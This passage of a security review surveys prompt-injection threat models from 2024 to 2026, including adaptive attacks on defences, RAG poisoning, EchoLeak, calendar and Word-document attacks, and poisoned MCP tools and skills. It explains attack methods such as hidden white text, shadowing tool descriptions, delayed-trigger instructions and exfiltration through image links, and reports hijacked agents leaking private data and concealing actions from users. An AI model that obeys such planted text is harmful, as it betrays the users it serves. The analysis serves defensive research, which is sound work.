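Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle in support. They accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it requires more computation than current technology can provide, so a defence that falls to a day on a cluster of graphics processors does not qualify.

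Apruzzese and colleagues had argued that real attackers choose whatever takes the least effort, which suggests that a defence could succeed by making attacks more laborious. The number of queries used in the search attack is one measure of that effort. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching and 46 with PIGuard. The highest median for any combination was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke. Even so, an attacker who would make 13 queries is unlikely to give up at 14, so Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching add too little effort to deter attackers.

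Lack of feedback is a more plausible obstacle. The search received the target's response after every query, and against detectors it also received the detector's confidence. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets neither. Similarly, in its July 2026 system card (safety test report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the threat model of its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers do not know the target deployment and risk detection each time they try again. This is a reasonable description of attackers who have to practise on the victim, but less so of those who can subscribe to the same product and practise on their own account.

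An attacker can also spread the cost over many victims. If an attack costs C to develop, reaches N people, succeeds with probability q and earns v from each success, it pays when

N·q·v > C

Suppose developing an injection costs $1,000 and the attacker emails it to 10,000 people with a 1% chance of success. That gives 100 successes, so the attack pays if each is worth more than $10. A detector that cuts the success rate to 0.1% raises the break-even value to $100 per success, which may make the mass mailing pointless. The same detector would not protect a company whose mailbox is worth $100,000 to one patient attacker. Nasr and colleagues also think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Assuming an unrestricted budget is therefore right when claiming that a defence is robust, but too generous to the attacker when estimating how many ordinary users will suffer an attack.

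### What repetition adds

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

By this formula, an attacker facing a defence that stops 99% of attacks (p = 1%) has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 99% in 500.

Independence often fails because some cases are much harder than others. If an attack works half the time on two cases out of 100 and never on the other 98, the average success rate is again 1%, but after 100 attempts on each case the attacker has broken two cases, not the 63 the formula predicts. Whenever p varies between cases in this way, applying the formula to the average overstates how many cases will be broken.

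Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 show the effect. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, to make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. In those 13, roughly 1.7% of attempts succeeded, three times the overall average. Someone whose set-up resembles one of the 13 therefore faces more risk than the average or the formula suggests.

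An attacker who learns from failure will do better on later attempts than on the first, as the search attack did. But a defender who notices the failures can block the sender or add a filter, which may make later attempts less likely to succeed or prevent them entirely. Tests that allow a fixed number of attempts usually include the attacker's learning but not the defender's response.

### Attempts in system cards and competitions

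In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four leading developers. Only Anthropic showed how attack success rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks submitted to public competitions. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate with 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan chose attacks that work on many models, and Anthropic leaves out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks fit those models too well. Every attempt reuses an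 existing attack, so the results don't show how the models would fare against an attacker who learns from each attempt.

The same system card gives results for two versions of Shade on the 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained both versions on these scenarios using earlier Claude models. It trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts. The last column shows the results with Anthropic's probes added, which inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them.

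| Model, with extended reasoning | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Both versions of the attacker had the same access and the same 200 attempts, yet the success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%. The difference came from practice before the first counted attempt, so a threat model that limits attempts but not preparation leaves out most of the attacker's resources. The probes cut successful attempts on Opus 5 by four-fifths, which would help greatly against an attacker with one try, but the newer attacker still broke every scenario. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and a useful stress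 test.

Fable 5.1 did badly in these tests partly because a safeguard against hostile users helped the attacker who injects content. When a classifier detects a request for help with hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Injections in coding tasks often trigger the classifier, and Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack. The newer attacker succeeded only when Opus 4.8 answered, and failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier decides which model answers each request. The same substitution probably explains why the older attacker's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, when Anthropic first included the substitution in its tests.

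In tests of browser agents across 110 scenarios, with ten attempts each, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the company's strongest safeguards on. The attackers had developed the attack texts against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result is little evidence of how well the current safeguards would withstand an attack designed against them.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are averages, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of cases on Sol, the most capable version, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. On an earlier edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic reported success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Sol was the most vulnerable of the three in OpenAI's figures and the least vulnerable in Anthropic's, so a buyer would have to decide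 which attacker to worry about before ranking them.

Competitions supply many of the attacks that these benchmarks reuse. In one competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents without the user noticing, and they succeeded against all 13 models. Dziemian (2026) reports the results for Gray Swan, which released them in March 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, helped publish the results and values such contests as a test under adversarial pressure.

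The average success rate in a contest is hard to interpret because it mixes experts, beginners and people who submit the same text repeatedly. Nasr and colleagues compared their contestants with the search attack on 29 scenarios. As a group, the contestants broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. Three contestants tried every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. "Human attacker" can therefore mean one typical person, one expert or several hundred people working in parallel, and a threat model should specify which.

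A contest in which everyone fails is also hard to interpret. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 public attempts. If those attempts were independent, the success rate for attackers of that kind is probably below 0.05% per attempt. Willison objected that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, and the two versions of Shade show how large the difference between attackers can be.

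### Treating the model as untrusted

To open a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the request against a policy and does not try to judge whether the program is malicious. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls for similar checks around agents, because a model trained to refuse attacks does so only with some probability. Even if it refuses 99% of the time, an attacker can look for attacks that it doesn't refuse.

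Pirch and colleagues treat the language model as an untrusted user. They compare the agent's runtime to an operating system's kernel, and its tools to the system calls through which programs make requests to the kernel. All four agents they studied fall short of this design. They mix trusted and untrusted text in a single context, and their written security rules only guide the model, so later text can override those rules.

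Permission checks alone are not enough, because the kernel cannot distinguish an email the user wanted from one an attacker requested unless it has access to the user's request.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from outside. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send the latest meeting notes to a client whose address appears in a recent message. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the system would proceed like this:

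1. A planning model sees the user's request and no outside content. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, find the client's message, extract the address, send the notes there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the client's message and returns the address. It cannot add a step to the program or send instructions back to the planner.
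4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address carries a tag showing that it came from an outside email.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it. The system can also ask the user to confirm a call that breaks the policy.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) traces the separation into two models to an earlier proposal by Willison. CaMeL added the tags and policies, and the example shows why they are necessary. If the client's message contains an instruction to forward all invoices to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. But the message could cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as the client's. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an injection cannot alter the subject or body of an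 email, but the recipient comes from untrusted text and keeps its untrusted label. If the policy then denies the call, the user's legitimate request fails. If it allows the call, the notes may go to the attacker. If it requires the user's approval, the user has to spot the wrong address.

### What the design still trusts, and what it costs

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that outside text cannot make the agent call a function that the plan did not include, as long as the quarantined model controls no part of the plan. This guarantee holds however persuasive the text is and however often the attacker tries. It does not cover false values inside a planned call, which are left to the policies.

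CaMeL also assumes that the user's request can be trusted, so it offers no protection when the user wants to cause harm or pastes in a stranger's text. The planner must also translate the request into a suitable program, since a poor plan can do damage even without an attacker.

Setting correct policies may be the hardest requirement. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on a GitLab issue, which should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change, and the system has to determine the new ones while the agent's context already contains text from strangers. Wiping the context would be safe, but the agent would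 lose track of its work.

CaMeL also needs tools whose actions have a clear meaning. A policy can say who may receive an email, but a rule about mouse clicks is nearly useless because the same click might open a menu or delete an account. Agents that operate a browser or desktop often have only clicks and keystrokes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website. It relies on help from the site's developers, so the user has to trust them too.

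A program can leak information without making a forbidden tool call. For example, it might contact an outside server only if a private value is above some threshold, so the contact reveals that the value is above it. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's designers analysed leaks of this kind, along with leaks through error handling and timing. A strict mode tracks the first two, and the interpreter withholds the clock that their timing example needs. *PolicySniff* assumes an attacker who runs programs on the same graphics processor as the victim's model and measures how long they take. This attacker needs no injected text and sees no tool calls, and nothing in CaMeL's interpreter addresses what other customers can observe on shared hardware.

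The loss of usefulness is mainly in tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. An agent that follows the to-do list in a shared document takes its plan from outside text, which CaMeL forbids. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to a program that loads new code while it runs, a convenience that operating systems have never made entirely safe. Nasr and colleagues say that designs of this kind suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That should help with badly written plans, but even a perfect planner cannot know what instructions a document contains before the agent reads it.

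Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of the test that broke twelve defences because their attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios, where the plan does not depend on outside text. Its absence from the results is therefore not evidence that it survived the same test. Nasr and colleagues recommend testing such designs on tasks where the plan partly depends on outside text. Attacks that keep to the user's task but change a detail would also be a suitable test, because a fixed plan does not rule them out and *On Task, Off Track* found that they succeed far more often than attacks with unrelated goals.

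## Shared documents, email and calendars as entry points, 2024 to 2026

An organisation's mailboxes, shared folders and calendars contain text from strangers, though they seem safer than the open web because outsiders need an account to open them. That text can do harm only if it is somewhere the assistant looks, the assistant retrieves it and the model acts on it. Papers have often tested one of these steps and assumed the others.

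### Five texts among millions

Assistants with a retrieval store usually search it by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. A program called the retriever computes an embedding for the user's question, ranks the stored texts by how similar their embeddings are to it, and passes the top few texts to the model. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

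*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then inserts five texts into the store the model retrieves from. The researchers tested 100 target questions on each of three stores. PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions with a store of 2.7 million texts, 99% with 5.2 million and 91% with 8.8 million.

The attacker cannot read the store or query the model, and in the black-box version cannot query the retriever either. But the attacker does know the exact question. Each inserted text consists of a copy of the question, which attracts the retriever, and a false passage of about 30 words, which misleads the model. The team also tried other texts on the smallest store:

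| Inserted text | Attacker's share of the retrieved texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The copied question alone almost always failed, even though the retriever found it every time. On the 5.2-million-text store, the false passage succeeded for every question without the copied question, so adding it matters more in some collections than in others.

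The model received only the top five texts, so an attacker who inserted five could supply nearly all of its input. The millions of legitimate texts made little difference, much as extra clean data had little effect on the training attacks of Souly and colleagues.

### Who can write to the store

*PoisonedRAG* justifies the attacker's write access differently for each kind of document store. For a store built from Wikipedia, it cites an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of the articles. Carlini and colleagues made that estimate for Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots, so it is less relevant to a store that is updated from the live pages. For a store built from the web, the attacker can publish a website. For a company's private store, the only attacker the paper mentions is an insider.

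Later papers have mostly still assumed that the attacker has write access, but changed how much. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that most attacks need enough poisoned texts to outnumber the correct ones, and uses only one poisoned text per question. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also inserts one text per question, but leaves open whether any particular deployment would allow this.

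*TriShieldRAG* (2026) argues that an attacker could realistically have write access, because anyone who can edit a shared wiki page has it and need not be an insider. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) gives a similar reason and adds that nobody can strictly check every document in such a collection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points to product reviews and support tickets, which customers write and a company may index. These reasons justify the assumption for document stores that accept public contributions, but they don't show that an outsider can add a page to a company's internal manual.

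Two other papers question whether write access is enough. *DisarmRAG* (2025) argues that models can often correct themselves when they read a false passage, so it also assumes that the attacker can tamper with the retriever and distribute the altered copy through a public model repository. The victim then has to install that copy, which is a much stronger assumption than the ability to edit a wiki page. *Confundo* (2026) objects that earlier tests often used extremely short documents. Real systems split long documents into chunks before indexing them, which can separate the part of an attack that gets the text retrieved from the part that misleads the model.

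### Whether the assistant retrieves the text

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) criticise tests of prompt injection that guarantee the malicious text will be retrieved. In some, the user asks about the latest email, which is the attacker's, and in others the user's question has to contain special trigger words. When they put ordinary malicious instructions into 11 standard document collections and asked natural questions, the retriever never returned the instructions.

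This seems to conflict with *PoisonedRAG*, where false passages often reached the model without any help. Those passages probably got through because they were about the question. An instruction to run a command is unrelated to a question about travel expenses, for example, so it ranks below every document on that topic.

Chang and colleagues solved the problem with a short prefix. If q is the user's question, d the malicious instruction, x the prefix and E the embedding model, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

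f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x + d))

where sim measures similarity and x + d is the prefix followed by the instruction. With five places available, the text reaches the model if f(x) is higher than the score of the fifth-best legitimate document. The search begins by drawing prefixes at random and scoring each one. It then makes the tokens in the best prefixes more likely in the next draw, and repeats.

Prefixes as short as ten tokens achieved nearly 100% retrieval across all 11 collections and eight embedding models. A search on OpenAI's embedding models cost as little as $0.21 per question. In one full test, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single poisoned message made a group of GPT-4o agents send out the user's login keys in over 80% of trials.

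The attacker in these tests cannot read the mailbox and adds only one item to it. But to run the search, the attacker must know the question in advance and have access to the embedding model the victim's system uses. Anyone can query a commercial embedding model, but a company may not disclose which one its product uses. The assumption that planted text will reach the model is therefore close to sound if the attacker can guess the question and identify the embedding model. It is too generous for an attacker who writes without regard to retrieval.

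### EchoLeak and the outside sender

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and chats. Outsiders cannot query it, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use it to steal data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which begins with an email that can come from any address.

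The victim doesn't have to click anything or even open the message. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and both listed it as needing no user interaction. That is true of the email, but the attack runs only when the victim asks Copilot a question. Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025) includes this in its threat model, which assumes that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally in normal work.

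The attack also requires Copilot to retrieve the email in response to that question. Ravia did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so Aim Labs could not tailor a prefix to it. Aim Labs instead wrote one long email and expected Copilot to divide it into chunks. Each section began as a guide to a different workplace topic, such as staff induction or leave, and repeated the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

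Several safeguards then failed in turn. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions passed the email because the text appeared to address the human recipient. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links written in an alternative format. By using that format for an image, the attacker could make the victim's browser automatically request an address containing private data. The browser was supposed to load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request, so the data left through Teams.

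The attacker used the victim's access to company material, and anything in Copilot's context could leak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. It told Fortune (2025) that no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips such links and images from outside content.

EchoLeak showed that outsiders, and not only the insiders mentioned in *PoisonedRAG*, can threaten a company's private store. Copilot searches the mailbox along with everything else, so anyone outside the company can write to the store by sending an email. Microsoft had already considered this threat, since it was screening email for injections, and Greshake and colleagues had warned about Copilot in 2023. Microsoft's safeguards depended on the narrower assumptions that an injection would look like an instruction to an AI and that requests to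 Microsoft's own domains were safe.

A similar attack, Shadowleak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says the researchers reported success in every repeated test. Here the research agent sent the request from the provider's servers, so a rule in the victim's browser could not have stopped it, and the victim's company might have had no record of it.

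### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Anyone who knows a person's email address can usually send them a meeting invitation. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used invitations, emails and shared documents to attack Google's Gemini in its web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. They put simple instructions in the subject of an invitation or email. The victim then only had to ask Gemini about upcoming events, messages or files for the attack to work.

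The instructions made Gemini misuse the permissions it had to act for its user. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks on their own accounts. Some affected only Google's services, for example by deleting calendar events. Others opened windows in a connected home, switched on a boiler, sent private data out through a web browser, or started a video stream through Zoom, a separate app on the phone.

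In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) note that the calendar attack may never activate, because the assistant must first retrieve the invitation in response to a question. They also describe a way around assistants that refuse to change their plan after reading outside text. The planted text tells the model to wait for a later message, such as the user saying thanks. The plan for the first request stays the same, but the instruction remains in the conversation and takes effect when that message arrives.

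Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Their method combines the possible damage with a likelihood score, the average of six ratings from 0 to 3. The ratings cover the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge, preparation time and window of opportunity, and how much the victim has to do. None of them measures how often Gemini retrieves the text or obeys it. Averaging also lets five easy requirements outweigh a nearly impossible one. An attack that needs inside knowledge of how the assistant works (0) but is as easy as possible in every other respect (3) scores

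(5 × 3 + 0) / 6 = 2.5

which counts as "very likely". The calendar attack itself needs little more than an address, so this flaw matters less for it, but the 73% does not estimate how often such attacks would succeed.

The team reported the techniques to Google in February 2025. Google called them "theoretical", though the team had recorded them working on Google's products. Before the study came out, Google had added injection classifiers, stricter handling of web addresses and more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. If the user has to approve opening a window, the attacker can no longer rely only on the user asking about today's meetings. Nassi and colleagues estimated that the mitigations could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

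The researchers wanted to disprove a belief they attributed to industry, that attacks on deployed language-model products need white-box access, expensive hardware and specialist skills. Their demonstrations are good evidence against that belief, and they fit the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers prefer simple tactics. Researchers had been warning about malicious instructions in everyday messages for two years, so the entry point is better described as a foreseen risk than as an overturned assumption.

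### Word documents that pass instructions on

In July 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy disclosed an attack on Copilot for Word that spreads from one document to the next. His blog post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) describes an attacker who hides instructions in a document and gets it to the victim, for example through a compromised website that the victim trusts. The attacker needs no access to the victim's Microsoft account. When the victim drafts a report with that document as a source, Copilot follows the instructions, alters the report and copies the hidden text into it. The same thing happens when a colleague later uses the report as a source, even if the original document is gone.

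In one demonstration, instructions in a document, written in small white text on a white background, made Copilot halve the financial figures in a report. A reader would not notice the text, but Copilot receives the words without their formatting. The victim may not have to choose the file, because Copilot can find a poisoned document by itself while searching the victim's OneDrive for relevant material, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

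The attack uses Copilot's permission to write in the victim's document, then relies on colleagues' trust in the victim's work. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out that every step of its spread requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot again while the infected file is in the model's context. Måløy showed that the chain works, but how far it would spread through a real company depends on how often employees reuse each other's files in this way.

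Måløy reported the attack on 6 March 2026. In April Microsoft released a new editing feature that blocked his original wording, but he got past it with different instructions. On 14 July the company upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5, and a day later he reproduced the attack on the newer GPT-5.6. The attack still worked when he published on 28 July, so he withheld the exact text. Microsoft advised users to be careful with unfamiliar content and to review what Copilot writes.

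Måløy argues that a model has to read a text to judge whether it is safe, and by then the text has already influenced it. Security researcher Bruce Schneier had reached a similar conclusion about the calendar study, writing in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) that there is no way to block such attacks as a class. Both arguments are strong against defences that rely on the model's judgement. A system like CaMeL, which follows a fixed plan, relies less on that judgement, but false figures in a source document could still reach the report.

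Researchers had foreseen this risk too. Måløy cites Morris II, an earlier research worm that spread through email assistants. Greshake and colleagues had also shown something similar in their mock application. Microsoft itself had written in June that prompting alone was not a reliable security boundary.

The attack creates a problem for defences that trust internal text but not external text. Reddy and Gujral had suggested tagging email from external senders so that the model would not follow instructions in it. Måløy had also found that hidden instructions in external emails could make Copilot in Outlook misreport meeting times or put internal material into a reply to the attacker. iTnews reports that Microsoft's fix works only if the customer has switched on the label for external senders. Such a label could identify the first poisoned Word document if it arrived by external email, but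 the next one would count as internal because a colleague wrote it with Copilot's help. To catch it, the system would have to record which passages came from outside and keep that record attached as people copy, edit and share the file.

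## Tool outputs, tool descriptions and add-ons, 2025 to 2026

A defence that checks an agent's tool calls needs information about what each tool does. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gets this information from a registry. The system turns an agent's work into a graph showing which text led to which tool call and where the data went, and it checks each call against security rules before the tool runs. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it cut the average attack success rate to 3%.

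In their threat model, Wang and colleagues trust the language model and assume that tools behave "according to their specified semantics". The attacker knows which tools the agent has and writes emails, web pages or other content for the agent to process, but cannot tamper with the tools. Wang and colleagues state that they do not protect against a tool that returns false output.

This assumption is reasonable if the agent's developer also wrote the tools. In function calling, the developer gives the model a list of functions, and the code behind them can do only what the developer's application allows. A tool would be malicious only if the developer was the attacker or someone had broken into the developer's systems. AgentDojo's tools came with the benchmark and weren't malicious either, so the 3% applies only to attackers who write data.

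The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, let strangers supply the tools. An MCP server is a program, running on the user's computer or somebody else's, that offers tools to any compatible agent and sends it a description of each one. More than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available when *AGENTARMOR* appeared in August 2025. Two months later the coding agent Claude Code introduced skills, and community registries soon listed tens of thousands of them. The assumption is therefore sound for an agent with a fixed set of in-house tools, but too strict for one that accepts add-ons from strangers, as several popular agents already did when the paper came out.

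### Three powers over a tool

Posting a comment that an uncompromised tool will fetch is much easier than gaining control of the tool itself, and it lets the attacker do different things. Papers often treat both as a single power, control over tools. Li's foothold C3, for example, covers an attacker who controls a tool's description or its output.

| Power | What the attacker needs | When it takes effect | What it allows |
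|---|---|---|---|
| Write data that an honest tool returns | permission to post or send something | when the agent fetches that data | steering the agent for the rest of the task |
| Write a tool's description | a tool that the victim connects, or a way to alter its text | as soon as the agent loads the description | steering the agent's use of any tool |
| Operate the tool | a tool that the victim connects and uses | when the agent calls the tool, or earlier if installation runs code | reading or changing whatever passes through it |

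Someone who operates a tool usually has all three powers, whereas someone who can post a comment has only the first.

### Data from an honest tool

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) used the official MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. In the demonstration, the user has one public repository (a project's collection of files) and several private ones. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue to report a problem with the public project, so the attacker posts one containing instructions for an agent.

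The user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the project's open issues. The agent read the attacker's issue, opened the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on the public repository, where the attacker could read it. The information included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

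Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so the attack also assumes that the user has chosen to allow every call or approves calls without reading them. Invariant Labs, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, wrote that many users allow every call, but gave no figure. It tested the attack on demonstration repositories and reported no success rate.

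GitHub's server worked as specified throughout, so the assumption about tools in *AGENTARMOR* holds here, and its threat model covers this attacker. A threat model can reasonably treat a tool as trusted and the data it returns as untrusted. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server alone and suggested, among other measures, limiting an agent to one repository per session. That limit would have prevented this leak, but it would also block legitimate work across two projects.

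Fourteen months later, on 21 July 2026, Manifold Security reported a similar weakness in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects. According to *Invisible Ink* (2026), the attacker hides text in the description of a pull request. A human reviewer's browser does not display the text, but the reviewer's AI assistant reads it and can then leak data from unrelated projects. Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the assistant can reach those projects because it works with the developer's permissions. Microsoft had already built a safeguard, but it did not cover one route.

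The attacker in this case must be able to open a pull request. In a company's private project, that may limit the attack to employees, contractors and people who have stolen their accounts, a much smaller group than everyone on GitHub.

### The description of a tool

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) reports two experiments on Cursor, a coding agent. In the first, the researchers connected a tool that added two numbers. Its code did nothing else, but its description contained instructions for the model to read two files and pass their contents in an extra input field. One file held settings for other MCP servers, which can include passwords, and the other held a private key for logging in to other computers. The agent complied. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

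The attacker in that experiment has to operate the tool as well as write its description, in order to receive what the agent sends to it. In the second experiment, which demonstrated an attack Invariant Labs calls shadowing, the attacker only had to write the description. The researchers also connected a trusted tool for sending email, and the adding tool's description now claimed that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a certain address. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, the agent sent the message to the attacker. It did not have to call the adding tool at all.

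Invariant Labs and Microsoft (2025) class these attacks, known as tool poisoning, as a form of indirect prompt injection. The mechanism is the same, but a poisoned email often fails because the agent never retrieves it, whereas agents normally load the descriptions of connected tools along with the user's request.

Tool descriptions written by strangers also cause problems for defences that separate trusted text from outside text. Wang and colleagues describe the system prompt as the developer's instructions plus the list of available tools, so a stranger's description would appear in a part of the input that normally belongs to the developer. CaMeL keeps outside content away from the model that writes the plan, but that model still needs information about what the tools are for. If this information comes from a stranger's description, an attacker can influence the plan before it is fixed.

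An MCP server can change a tool's description after a user approves it, so approving a tool once is not enough. Invariant Labs recommended that agents show users the full description and store a digital fingerprint of the approved version to detect changes.

The two experiments show that the attack was possible in one product in spring 2025, but not how often it succeeds against current models. Island's *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* (2026) points out that a hidden instruction in a description does harm only if the model follows it.

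### The tool itself

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The owner of Postmark, a service for sending email, publishes an official MCP server on GitHub. A developer copied that code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's public record of the malicious package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms the version and the method.

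In this attack, the agent gives the tool a recipient, a subject and a message, and the tool correctly reports that it has sent the email. The attack involves no prompt injection, so a model that resisted every hostile instruction would be just as exposed. The system in *AGENTARMOR* would not help either, because its graph would show one email going to the person the user named.

The scale of the damage is uncertain. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The guess assumes that a fifth of the weekly downloads were active users, each from a separate organisation. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total and says that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September, eleven days before the OSV record appeared. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact,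 but that did not remove it from computers that already had it installed.

A remote server normally has access only to what the agent sends it, so its operator may use the tool's description to get more. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports a server found in circulation that did this. It offered to format and summarise text and behaved normally for the first three tool calls, so a reviewer who made one or two test calls would have seen nothing wrong. After that, it changed the text it supplied to the agent, adding instructions to search the user's machine for login keys, cloud passwords and command histories and to hide this from the user.

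On 10 August 2026 a single GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests in 74 minutes, most of them proposing to add this server to other people's projects. When Fogel reviewed the requests less than a day later, none had been merged. The case is good evidence that somebody tried the attack outside a laboratory, but no victims have been identified from it.

### How common hostile tools are

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most careful counts of malicious skills. The team collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762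 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original sample.

The true number is probably higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and skills that matched none of the patterns were never run. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% of those 413 to be attacks that the test had missed, and another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in time. If the 1.9% rate held for all 4,130, the test would have missed about 78 attacks among them.

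Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, in *ClawHub Security Signals*. Two of them work for the foundation behind OpenClaw, and the other four work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners they compared. Their verdicts come almost entirely from a language model that reads the results of three scanners, and no person checked the published labels. They also cite an earlier audit of ClawHub by the company that exposed postmark-mcp.

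| Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
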